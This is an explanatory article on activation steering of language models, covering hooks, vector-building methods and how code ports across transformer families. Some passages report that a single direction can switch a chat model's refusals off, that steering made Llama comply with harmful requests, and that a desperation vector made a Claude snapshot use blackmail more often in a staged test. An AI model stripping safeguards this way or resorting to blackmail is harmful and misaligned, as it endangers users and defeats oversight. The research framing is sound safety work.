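# Activation steering of language models: methods and portability across model architectures

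## What is activation steering, and what does a hook do?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs by editing the numbers it computes between input and output. The model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay the same. In the most common version, a researcher finds a list of numbers that corresponds to some trait, such as flattery or refusal, and adds it to the model's internal state at one depth in the network as the model processes each token (a word or piece of a word). Adding the list tends to strengthen the trait, and subtracting it tends to weaken it. Researchers use the technique to control outputs, to study what a model represents internally, and to test how robust safety training is.

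### The residual stream

Most of the models in question are decoder-only transformers, networks that take in a text and predict its next token. Steering papers usually describe them in the terms of Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, which share a design but have different weights; "layer 13" means the block with index 13. A block has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

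h′ = h + Attention(h and the vectors of earlier tokens)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call the running vector the residual stream. Blocks only add to it, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything earlier blocks have added. The stream holds d numbers per token, where d, the hidden size, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is any list of numbers that the model computes for a token inside the network. In work on steering, the word usually means the residual stream at a particular block.

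This additive design makes steering simple. If we add a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the stream after block ℓ, αv stays in the stream to the end unless a later block writes its negative. It affects the output directly because the unembedding receives a shifted vector and so produces shifted scores. It also affects the output indirectly, because all the blocks after ℓ compute from a changed input and therefore write different things, including things that attention passes on to later tokens. This indirect effect is hard to predict from v alone. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the effect of a fixed vector depends on the state it is added to and on the rest of the network's computation.

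### What the hook does

PyTorch, the software library behind much of this work, represents a model as a nest of modules: the whole model is one, each block is one, and so are the attention and the MLP inside it. A hook is a function that the user attaches to a module. According to the documentation page PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook runs every time the module has computed an output, and receives the module, its input and that output. If the hook returns nothing, the output goes on unchanged. If it returns a value, that value takes the output's place. Registering a hook gives the user a handle, and calling the handle's remove() function detaches the hook again. (The page documents a global version that attaches to all modules at once, which PyTorch intends only for debugging and profiling. Steering code normally uses the version for a single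 module, register_forward_hook.)

A steering run needs hooks for two jobs, first to record activations and then to change them. The user starts with contrastive pairs, matched texts that differ in the behaviour of interest, and runs them through the model while a hook on block ℓ saves the activations. Subtracting the mean of the negative examples from the mean of the positive ones gives v. The user then attaches a second hook to the same block, one that replaces h with h + αv, generates text, and removes the hook. In PyTorch-style pseudocode, with L for the layer:

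```python
def record(text):                     # activation of the last token after block L
    saved = []
    handle = model.blocks[L].register_forward_hook(
        lambda module, inputs, output: saved.append(output[-1]))
    model(text); handle.remove()
    return saved[0]

v = mean(record(t) for t in positives) - mean(record(t) for t in negatives)

handle = model.blocks[L].register_forward_hook(
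    lambda module, inputs, output: output + alpha * v)
print(model.generate(prompt))
handle.remove()
```

The recording hook returns nothing, so it doesn't change the run. The steering hook adds the vector on every forward pass, and the model makes a new pass for each token it generates, so the steering continues throughout the answer. Forgetting the last line is a common mistake. The hook then stays attached and steers every later run, including those meant to record activations for the next vector. Layer numbers also need care, because some papers add the vector to the input of layer ℓ, which is the same place as the output of block ℓ − 1.

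### An example with three numbers

Take a toy model with d = 3 and two contrastive pairs. The recorded activations might look like this:

| | Positive | Negative | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1 | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 1) |
| Pair 2 | (5, 2, 1) | (3, 3, 2) | (2, −1, −1) |
| Mean | (4, 1, 1) | (2, 2, 1) | (2, −1, 0) |

The steering vector is v = (2, −1, 0). The first two numbers are the same for both pairs, so averaging keeps them. The third number, which presumably reflects something else in the wording of the prompts, differs between the pairs and averages to zero.

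Suppose a new prompt produces the activation h = (1, 1, 4) at block ℓ. The hook returns (3, 0, 4) with α = 1 and (7, −2, 4) with α = 3. In the second case, the added vector 3v is longer than the original activation h, with a length of about 6.7 compared with about 4.2. Real models can tolerate only limited edits of this kind, and their text gets worse as α grows.

A strength α reported by someone else is also hard to interpret without the length of their v. Here v has length √5, or about 2.24. Many people first rescale v to length 1, and they would need α of about 2.24 to make the edit that α = 1 makes here.

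### Where the recipe comes from

By 2016, researchers had made generated faces smile by moving a network's internal state along a meaningful direction. Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for language models in 2022, but had to run an optimisation for each new one. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, showed that two forward passes could be enough. They recorded the activations of the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference, multiplied it by a coefficient and added it to the activations of another prompt. The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult without the vector and with a declaration of love when it was added. In GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and a hidden size of 1,600, a vector for weddings changed the topic more than 90% of the time at the best layer, against a baseline of about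 2%.

But a vector computed from a single pair of prompts is noisy. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited as Rimsky et al., 2024), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues argued that the single-pair method did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts, so they averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair consists of the same two-choice question followed by one answer letter or the other. Because the two texts differ in only one token, subtracting their activations removes nearly everything unrelated to the behaviour. They tested the vectors on Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added, and warned about sugar and fat with the vector subtracted.

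The method has hardly changed since then. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes a difference of means, scales it to unit length to get a vector v, and adds αv at layer 40 at every token position. The model always picks the most likely next token, so differences between outputs come only from α, and a run with α = 0 serves as the control. Most of the many other ways to obtain and apply a vector are variations on these steps.

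### How steering differs from prompting and fine-tuning

A prompt also changes a model's activations, since the model computes them from the text. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) analysed prompts as a form of steering and found that a prompt shifts the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. A constant vector makes the same shift at every token, which may be part of why it often does worse than prompting.

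How far steering falls behind prompting depends on the request, and steering seems much better suited to conveying a disposition than to producing a specific word. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, scored answers from 0 to 4 on a combination of the target trait, instruction-following and fluency. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, plain prompting averaged 3.10 and difference-of-means steering 1.98, while the model with neither averaged 0.81. Steering scored 2.76 on broad goals such as sounding enthusiastic, not far behind prompting, but only 0.07 when the answer had to contain a specific word or phrase.

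Steering can still add to the effect of a prompt. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to answers showing corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction by humans. The probability was 0.57 at baseline, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for the behaviour, and 0.93 with both the prompt and the vector. But sycophancy barely changed on the same kind of test. These tests also used multiple-choice questions, which are an easier setting than the free text Xu and colleagues used.

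Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt produces exactly the internal state that steering produces. Intuitively, prompts are finite strings of tokens, so the states they can reach form a countable set of isolated values in a continuous space, and adding v to one of them almost never lands on another. They extend the proof to vectors that come from the model's own activations, and show that even a vector built to force a match at one token fails to match at the next.

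The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the same counting argument shows that almost any change to the state, however tiny, moves it outside the set of states that prompts can produce. A prompt might still come very close to the steered state or yield the same text. The experiments are better evidence of a real gap. On three open-weight models, the researchers tried to work backwards from steered states to a prompt, and also tried prompts filled with many examples. Neither approach came near the steered states, though two search methods cannot settle whether some other prompt would come closer.

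Fine-tuning differs more obviously from steering, since it changes the weights by further training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data and adds little computation at run time. The user can also switch it off by removing a hook. Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two GPUs to fine-tune Llama 2 7B Chat on 1,000 examples, and less than five minutes on one GPU to make a vector. The two methods can also be combined, and for three of the seven behaviours tested, the vector moved the fine-tuned model further in both directions. Steering does resemble a change to the model's parameters in one respect. A constant vector added at a fixed place has the same effect as a bias term, an ordinary model parameter, so Turner and colleagues speak of "virtual bias terms".

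### Who can steer a model

A hook has to be attached to a module, so the user must be running the model's weights. Anyone with the hardware can do this with an open-weight model. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which one direction in the residual stream was enough to switch a chat model's refusals on or off. If a model is available only through an API, its activations stay on the developer's machines, so only the developer can steer it. Anthropic has done so with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, amplifying a vector for desperation in an unreleased snapshot made the model use blackmail more often in a staged scenario.

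A developer or host can give users some of this control. Anthropic has invited applications for an experimental steering API, which gave selected developers access to a subset of Claude's internal features, and warned that it might discontinue the API at any time. The website described in Neuronpedia's *Steering* lets visitors add features or their own vectors to the models it hosts and set the strength with a slider. In both cases, whoever runs the model decides what users can change, which is why nearly all the public evidence on steering comes from open-weight models.

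Steering work done on one model may not carry over to another, even with access to the second model's weights, because the code, the settings or the vector may not fit. The code depends on module names and on what a block returns, and both may differ between models. The settings are the layer, the strength and the token positions. Turner and colleagues' wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, while Panickssery and colleagues got their largest effects in Llama 2 7B around layer 13. The vector seems the least portable. A vector for GPT-2-XL has 1,600 numbers and cannot be added to a residual stream of another width, and equal width would not be enough. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing a model's behaviour. Two models could therefore behave identically but need different steering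 vectors.

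## How do the main steering methods build and apply a vector?

A steering method has to find a direction in activation space and then change activations along it. These two steps are largely independent, though a method's name often covers both. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) rebuilds five published methods from interchangeable parts. Two of them, DIM and CAA (Panickssery et al.), build the same kind of vector, a difference of means, but CAA adds the vector to the activations while DIM removes its direction from them. In tests of making Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, the ratio of intended effect to side effects was 6.50 for DIM and 0.87 for CAA. The two methods also used different prompt formats and edited different places in the network, which may explain part of the gap.

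In the formulas below, h is the activation of one token after a block, h⁺ and h⁻ are activations from positive and negative examples, and u is a direction scaled to length 1. The projection h·u measures how far h extends along u, and is computed by multiplying the matching entries of h and u and adding up the products.

### Building a direction from labelled examples

The difference of means is the simplest construction:

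v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

The method needs two sets of examples, which do not have to form pairs. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for prompts that have only a label, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. Matched pairs still help cancel content unrelated to the concept.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does need pairs when it works on differences, as in LAT (linear artificial tomography). For each pair, take δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻, and choose the unit vector u along which the differences are largest overall:

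u = the unit vector that maximises Σ (δᵢ·u)²

This u is the top eigenvector of the matrix Σ δᵢδᵢᵀ, the direction that the matrix stretches most. The toy pairs in the previous section had the differences (2, −1, 1) and (2, −1, −1). Their top component is (2, −1, 0)/√5, the same direction as the difference of means. But PCA software normally subtracts the mean first, which here would leave (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The top component would then be the third axis, which reflects only wording. One remedy is to flip the sign of a random half of the differences beforehand, so that their mean is close to zero. The sign of an eigenvector is also arbitrary, so the user must check whether u or −u points towards the positive examples.

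A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the activations. With logistic regression,

P(positive) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and u = w/‖w‖

The probe needs labeled examples, but they don't have to be paired. It also gives a threshold, m = −b/‖w‖, the projection at which it assigns both labels equal probability. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared probe directions with differences of means by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. For compassion, the similarity averaged 0.99 on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 on Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama but only 0.80 on Qwen, where the positive and negative examples overlapped more. The choice between the two methods therefore seems to matter mainly for concepts that a model does not separate cleanly.

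Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs) replace the straight-line probe with a curved predictor. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, train one at each block. It judges a new activation z by its similarity to the training activations xᵢ:

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / bandwidth)

M is a d × d matrix that sets how much each direction counts towards distance. It starts as the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance, and the algorithm then repeats two steps:

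1. Fit f(z) = Σ βᵢK(z, xᵢ) to the labels y, with β = K⁻¹y.
2. Set M to the average of ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training activations.

The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) points in the direction where a small change to the activation would alter the prediction most. M therefore grows along the directions that matter for the concept, and the next fit gives them more weight. The steering direction is the top eigenvector of the final M. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough. The method only needs gradients of the small predictor, not of the language model. The predictor may be nonlinear, but steering still adds one fixed direction at each block.

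The evidence on which construction works best is mixed. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the difference of means beat both PCA and probe weights. Beaglehole and colleagues report that RFMs could steer some concepts that earlier contrastive methods could not.

Part of the disagreement may come from the token at which researchers record the activation. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 512 concepts. They kept the prompts and the RFM algorithm fixed and changed only which of four chat-template tokens they recorded. Steering towards fears succeeded for 74.5% of concepts with the token that opens the assistant's header, and for 10.3% with the token that closes it. For moods, the closing token did better,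 at 99.0% compared with 72.5%. They found similar gaps with PCA, probes and differences of means. When a study compares algorithms at one fixed token, its results may therefore depend on the token as much as on the algorithm.

The paper's remedy starts half of the training prompts with a prefix that evokes the concept, then selects the token at each block that attends most to that prefix. This raised the average success rate from 49.3% with the closing marker to 78.2%. The full method also replaces the 0/1 labels with the amount of attention and selects which blocks to steer. It succeeded for about 95% of concepts.

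### Vectors from training, autoencoders and tasks

A vector can also come from gradient descent on the model's behaviour. The user starts with v = 0, adds it to the residual stream, and repeatedly changes v to improve some objective while the weights stay frozen:

v ← v + η ∇ᵥJ(v)

Here J is the objective and η the step size. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning on maths problems. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and a checker gives each answer a reward r. The update then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely:

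∇ᵥJ = average of (r − mean reward for the problem) × ∇ᵥ log P(answer)

Training a vector this way requires problems and a checker, but no examples of good and bad behaviour. It also requires gradients through every block after the vector. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the base model and a fully trained model. However, the vector mainly raised the probability of starting an answer with "To", and appending "To" to the prompts gave about 75% of the same gain. A trained vector can therefore improve the objective without representing the concept the researcher intended.

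Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide many directions at once. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few active features:

f(h) = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

h ≈ b_dec + Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the error of the approximation, with a penalty or limit that keeps most fᵢ at zero. Each dᵢ is a direction in the residual stream, and the user steers with feature i by taking v = dᵢ. The method needs no labelled examples, but training requires a very large number of activations from the particular model and layer, and someone must then find the right feature. Beaglehole and colleagues consider isolating a specific concept the main difficulty of such unsupervised methods. They also cite a success, in which Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make Claude's answers keep returning to the bridge.

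Task vectors and function vectors capture what a model infers from worked examples in its prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, tall →". A task vector is the residual-stream activation at the last token of such a prompt, recorded at block ℓ. To apply it, the user runs a prompt without the examples and overwrites the activation at its last token:

h′ = v_task

A function vector comes from a small set A of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a block:

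v_function = Σ over heads in A of (the head's mean output at the last token, over many prompts for the task)

The attention output matrix first converts each chosen head's output to d numbers, so that the sum of these outputs fits the residual stream, where the user adds it. Researchers choose the heads by causal mediation analysis, which Torop and colleagues list among the ways of deriving steering vectors. The researchers run the model on prompts whose worked examples have shuffled answers, replace one head's output at a time with its mean output on unshuffled prompts, and keep the heads that do most to restore the right answer.

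### Changing the residual stream

Fixed addition, h′ = h + αv, adds the same scaled vector to the activation at every steered token. Panickssery and colleagues apply it at one layer, while Beaglehole and colleagues apply it at every layer, with a separate vector for each.

Removing a direction depends on the token:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

The removal sets the activation's component along u to zero (h′·u = 0), whatever its original value. A later block can add a component along u back into the residual stream, which is presumably why the DIM method in *SteeringSafety* repeats the removal at the input of every block and at every attention and MLP output.

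Steering to a target projection generalises removal:

h′ = h + (t − h·u)u

Setting t = 0 gives the removal formula. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran et al., 2025) built u from the same requests with and without a formatting instruction, such as a demand for JSON output. It set t to the mean projection of the prompts that contained the instruction. When the prompt had no instruction, steering raised compliance from around 10% to around 30% across four models.

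Suppose that h·u = 2 for some token and the target is 5. The rule adds 3u. A token that already stands at 5 gets no change, whereas fixed addition of 3u would push it to 8. The target rule also works downwards, so it pulls a token at 7 back to 5. To avoid that, Herbster and colleagues apply the rule only where h·u lies below the probe's threshold m. They also propose mirror steering, which reflects such tokens across the threshold:

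h′ = h + 2α(m − h·u)u if h·u < m, and h′ = h otherwise

With α = 1 the reflection is exact, and a larger α overshoots. If m = 3.5, the rules change the projection as follows:

| h·u before | Fixed addition of 3u | Target 5 | Target 5, only below 3.5 | Mirror at 3.5, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

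Just below the threshold, mirror steering makes much smaller changes than the target rule. The target rule moves a token at 3.4 to 5 but leaves a token at 3.6 unchanged. Mirror steering moves the token at 3.4 only to 3.6. Errors in the threshold should therefore do less harm under mirror steering.

### Fixed addition against projection-aware steering

Herbster and colleagues tested fixed addition and their two projection-aware rules on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. A malicious system prompt told the model to hide its own failure or dismiss a distressed user, and they tested whether steering could undo the effect. They trained the probes on 50 scenarios per trait, swept all layers and a range of strengths, and tested on 112 honesty scenarios and 40 emotional prompts. GPT-oss-120B scored the trait and the coherence of each answer from 0 to 100. For each rule, the researchers chose the setting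 with the strongest trait among those that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. The scores below give trait first and coherence second. They are best cases because they come from the same sweep used to choose the settings.

| | Llama, honesty | Llama, compassion | Qwen, honesty | Qwen, compassion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign system prompt, no steering | 93 / 95 | 81 / 94 | 94 / 95 | 83 / 95 |
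| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 31 / 94 | 20 / 91 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed addition | 75 / 89 | 78 / 87 | 80 / 93 | 71 / 95 |
| Malicious prompt, target below threshold | 77 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 66 / 92 | 77 / 95 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror | 62 / 89 | 71 / 95 | 54 / 93 | 78 / 95 |

All three rules recovered much of the lost trait. For honesty, fixed addition was clearly the strongest on Qwen, while the target rule was slightly ahead on Llama. The order was the same on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, where the researchers reused their earlier settings. Llama's honesty score on MASK rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target rule, 77.1% with fixed addition and 75.5% with the mirror.

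The case for projection-aware steering rests more on side effects. Without steering, Llama scored 82.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Under compassion steering, it scored 82.1% with the mirror, 78.3% with the target rule and about 75% with fixed addition. Under honesty steering, it scored 78.9% with the mirror, 65.8% with the target rule and roughly 69% with fixed addition. Herbster and colleagues explain that ordinary exam text had projections around or below the honesty threshold, so the target rule changed tokens that needed no correction. The target was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the mean of the honest examples, though each example was averaged over a whole answer, and such averages probably vary much less than single tokens. On Qwen, the target rule preserved capabilities under honesty steering too.

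Mirror steering looks safest, but it had the weakest effect of the three methods on Llama for both traits. Some of its advantage may come from steering less, and a comparison at equal trait scores would show how much. Over ten turns of compassion steering, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% under fixed addition but stayed stable under mirror steering.

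### Rotating the activation

The rules so far usually change the length of h as well as its direction. Rotation in a plane changes only the direction. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, use a plane spanned by two perpendicular unit vectors. One, b₁, is the steering direction. The other, b₂, comes from a PCA of the candidate directions at different layers. With p₁ = h·b₁ and p₂ = h·b₂, a rotation by the angle θ gives

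p₁′ = p₁ cos θ − p₂ sin θ

p₂′ = p₁ sin θ + p₂ cos θ

h′ = h + (p₁′ − p₁)b₁ + (p₂′ − p₂)b₂

If h = (3, 4, 12) and b₁ and b₂ are the first two axes, a rotation of about −53° in their plane gives (5, 0, 12) and keeps the vector's length at 13. No rotation in this plane can raise the projection on b₁ above 5, the length of the part of h that lies in the plane. This built-in limit is an attraction of the method. But like fixed addition, a fixed rotation ignores where the activation started, so the same rotation moves an activation already at (5, 0, 12) to (3, −4, 12), away from b₁.

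An earlier method, Angular Steering, instead sends every token to the same final angle:

h′ = h − p₁b₁ − p₂b₂ + √(p₁² + p₂²)(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

As Dang and Ngo print this formula, it keeps the length of the activation, because it replaces the part of h in the plane with another of equal length. They nevertheless argue that it distorts the length, and they offer their own formula as the correction. Their method produced more stable text than Angular Steering on eight models, at every angle they tried, but it also steered only selected layers, which may explain the improvement better than the length does.

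### Steering inside attention

Some methods add vectors inside individual attention heads. A head computes a query for each token and compares it with the keys of that token and the earlier ones. It then returns an average of the tokens' values, with more weight on those whose keys match the query. The simplest method adds a difference of means to the head's output. Torop and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the user computes a vector for every head, checks how well each one separates held-out examples, and steers only the best heads.

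Query-space steering adds the vector r to the query instead. With qᵢ for the query of token i, kⱼ for the key of token j, and d′ for the number of entries in each, the attention score changes as follows:

qᵢ′ = qᵢ + λr

score′(i, j) = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d′ + λ r·kⱼ/√d′

A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and only differences between scores affect those weights. If two tokens each had half of the attention and steering raises the score of one by 1, that token's share rises to 73%. If steering raises both scores equally, their shares stay the same. Adding one vector to all the keys therefore has no effect, because it shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount. Adding a vector to all the values adds it to the head's output, because the weights sum to 1. These results leave out rotary position embeddings, which many models apply to queries and keys before comparing them. If a hook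 adds r before that step, the shift in the score also depends on the distance between the tokens.

Torop and colleagues steered queries, values or both, and got the best results in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. But moving attention towards some tokens moves it away from others. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that, in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens received 80% of the attention. Query steering often drew attention away from these tokens, which the model presumably needs for its task. Query steering works only by changing attention, so a fix can't prevent every change. Luo and colleagues instead collect the key differences between high-attention and low-attention tokens and remove their main directions from r, only in the heads most at risk. They report 5 to 7 times less damage to other abilities, while keeping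 over 95% of the steering effect.

### What each method needs from a model

How easily a method can be ported depends largely on which model internals it touches. Residual-stream methods are the easiest to port. The code has to find a block's output and read or replace d numbers per token, and the user then records the activations for the examples again on the new model. Target and mirror steering also need a new threshold or target, which comes from the same recordings.

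Head-level methods also depend on how a model family arranges its heads, including how many there are, how large each one is, and which part of a matrix belongs to which head. In Llama 3.1 8B, four query heads share each set of keys and values, so a vector added to one set of values affects the output of four heads. Attention-guided token selection needs the attention weights, which fast attention code often doesn't store. Training a vector requires enough memory for gradients, and using SAE features requires an autoencoder made for that model and layer.

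| Method | Step | What it needs from the model | Work on a new model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means, linear probe, RFM | Build | Residual stream only | Record the labelled examples again |
| LAT | Build | Residual stream only | Record the matched pairs again |
| Attention-guided token selection | Build | Residual stream and attention weights | Make the attention code return its weights |
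| Trained vector | Build | Residual stream and gradients | Train the vector again |
| SAE feature | Build | Residual stream and a trained SAE | Find or train an SAE, then find the feature |
| Function vector | Build | Single heads | Search for the relevant heads again |
| Task vector | Build and apply | Residual stream only | Record the worked examples again |
| Fixed addition | Apply | Residual stream only | Set the strength again |
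| Removal of a direction | Apply | Residual stream, often attention and MLP outputs too | Locate these outputs in every block |
| Target projection, mirror steering | Apply | Residual stream only | Recompute the target or threshold |
| Rotation in a plane | Apply | Residual stream only | Recompute the plane and set the angle |
| Head-output steering | Build and apply | Single heads | Map the heads and rank them again |
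| Query-space steering | Build and apply | Queries of single heads | Locate the queries and check the position embeddings |

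## Which transformers can be hooked, and what differs between families?

Users can hook any transformer whose blocks can be accessed as separate modules, which includes nearly every open-weight language model. But code written for one family often fails on another. Many failures stop the program with an error, usually because a module has a different name. In other cases, the program runs without an error, but the hook steers only the first prompt in a batch, or adds the vector before a step that rescales it.

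### Three block layouts

Blocks differ most in where they normalise activations. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain g:

N(x) = g · x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries first.

GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 run attention and the MLP one after the other, and normalise the input of each:

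h′ = h + Attention(N₁(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(N₂(h′))

GPT-J and Pythia, two older families from the research group EleutherAI, run both parts in parallel from the same stream:

h_next = h + Attention(N₁(h)) + MLP(N₂(h))

Pythia has separate norms for attention and the MLP, while GPT-J uses one norm for both. *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*, a reference page for the interpretability library TransformerLens, describes the same shared norm in CodeGen and Cohere's models.

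OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalises the output of each part instead of the input. Hugging Face's *modular olmo2* (2024) contains the model's code in Transformers, the library from which most researchers load open-weight models. The code computes:

h′ = h + N₁(Attention(h))

h_next = h′ + N₂(MLP(h′))

Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 have norms on both sides:

h′ = h + N₂(Attention(N₁(h)))

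h_next = h′ + N₄(MLP(N₃(h′)))

The separate implementations of OLMo 2 in vLLM, a program for serving models, and Gemma 3 in MaxText, a library for training them, also normalise the attention output before adding it to the residual stream.

In all of these layouts, the block ends with a sum that it passes to the next block, so a hook on the block's output always turns h_next into h_next + αv. Later norms rescale the copy of the stream that attention or the MLP reads, but they do not change the stream itself.

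A hook on the attention or MLP output is less portable. Suppose the stream is h = (4, 4), attention returns (1, 1), and all gains are 1. The root mean square of (1, 1) is 1, so the stream becomes (5, 5) with or without an output norm. If a hook adds αv = (6, 0) to the attention output, the output becomes (7, 1). Its root mean square is 5, so an output norm reduces it to (1.4, 0.2).

| αv added to the attention output | Change in the stream without an output norm | Change in the stream with an output norm |
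| --- | --- | --- |
| (6, 0) | (6, 0) | (0.4, −0.8) |
| (12, 0) | (12, 0) | (0.41, −0.89) |

With the norm, the entry that the vector didn't touch changes most, and doubling the strength α does almost nothing, because the norm fixes the size of what attention adds to the residual stream and α can only change its direction. Someone who moved such a hook from Llama to OLMo 2 might conclude that the concept is hard to steer there.

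Removing a direction u at this point has a related problem. The norm's gains multiply each entry separately, so they can introduce a component along u into an output that had none. For example, (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), but gains of 1 and 2 turn it into (1, −2), which is not perpendicular to (1, 1).

Hooking the output norm solves the problem in both cases, because its output is added directly to the residual stream. However, the same module name can refer to different norms in different families. In OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, `post_attention_layernorm` normalises the attention output. In Llama, it normalises the MLP's input, so a vector added to its output changes what goes into the MLP but is not added directly to the stream.

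In Llama, a vector added to the attention output reaches the MLP of the same block. GPT-J and Pythia run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP doesn't receive the attention output of its own block, and the vector reaches only the following blocks.

### Module paths and attention heads

The table gives the layouts of some common dense decoders in the Transformers library. The path starts from the loaded model, here called model.

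| Family | Path to the blocks | Norm placement | Head layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | model.transformer.h | Before attention and before the MLP | One matrix for queries, keys and values, in three equal parts |
| GPT-J | model.transformer.h | One norm before parallel attention and MLP | Separate matrices |
| Pythia | model.gpt_neox.layers | Two norms before parallel attention and MLP | One matrix, interleaved head by head |
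| Llama 3, Mistral | model.model.layers | Before attention and before the MLP | Separate matrices; several query heads share keys and values |
| Phi-3 | model.model.layers | Before attention and before the MLP | One matrix for queries, keys and values |
| Qwen3 | model.model.layers | Before attention and before the MLP | As Llama 3, plus a norm on each head's queries and keys |
| Cohere | model.model.layers | One norm before parallel attention and MLP | Separate matrices |
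| Gemma 2 | model.model.layers | Before and after both | Several query heads share keys and values |
| Gemma 3, text only | model.model.layers | Before and after both | As Gemma 2, plus a norm on each head's queries and keys |
| Gemma 3 with vision | model.model.language_model.layers | Before and after both | As the text-only version |
| OLMo 2, OLMo 3 | model.model.layers | After both | Separate matrices; norms on queries and keys |

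Documentation can be wrong about such details, so the model code is more reliable. TransformerLens describes OLMo 2's norm on queries and keys as working head by head, but the Hugging Face code normalizes the entries of all heads together. Adding a vector to one head's queries before that norm therefore also rescales the other heads' queries.

Layouts can also differ between models in the same family. The first OLMo normalised inputs, and OLMo 2 moved the norms to the outputs. VaultGemma derives from Gemma 2 but drops the norms after attention and the MLP, according to Hugging Face's *Releases*. Mixture-of-experts models usually keep the block's outer structure and replace the MLP, while some newer designs also replace attention or the single residual stream.

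Head-level methods depend on the query, key and value layout in the last column, though none of these differences matters much for a vector added to the whole residual stream. Pythia's fused matrix stores the queries, keys and values of the first head, then those of the second, and so on. Code that takes the first third of the output as queries works for GPT-2, but in Pythia it would get a mixture of queries, keys and values from a third of the heads. CodeGen splits its matrix into four parts and stores queries, values and keys in that order within each.

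Many programs compute head size by dividing the hidden size by the number of heads, which can give the wrong number. The smallest Gemma 3 model has a hidden size of 640 and four heads, so this method gives 160 numbers per head. According to notes for Forgather, a third-party software project, the real figure is 256, so the heads together produce 1,024 numbers before the output matrix reduces them to 640.

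### Tuples and tensors

Some modules return a tensor (an array of numbers), while others return a tuple whose first item is that tensor. The return type can also change between versions of a library. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that Llama and Qwen blocks switched from tuples to tensors in Transformers 4.54, which caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

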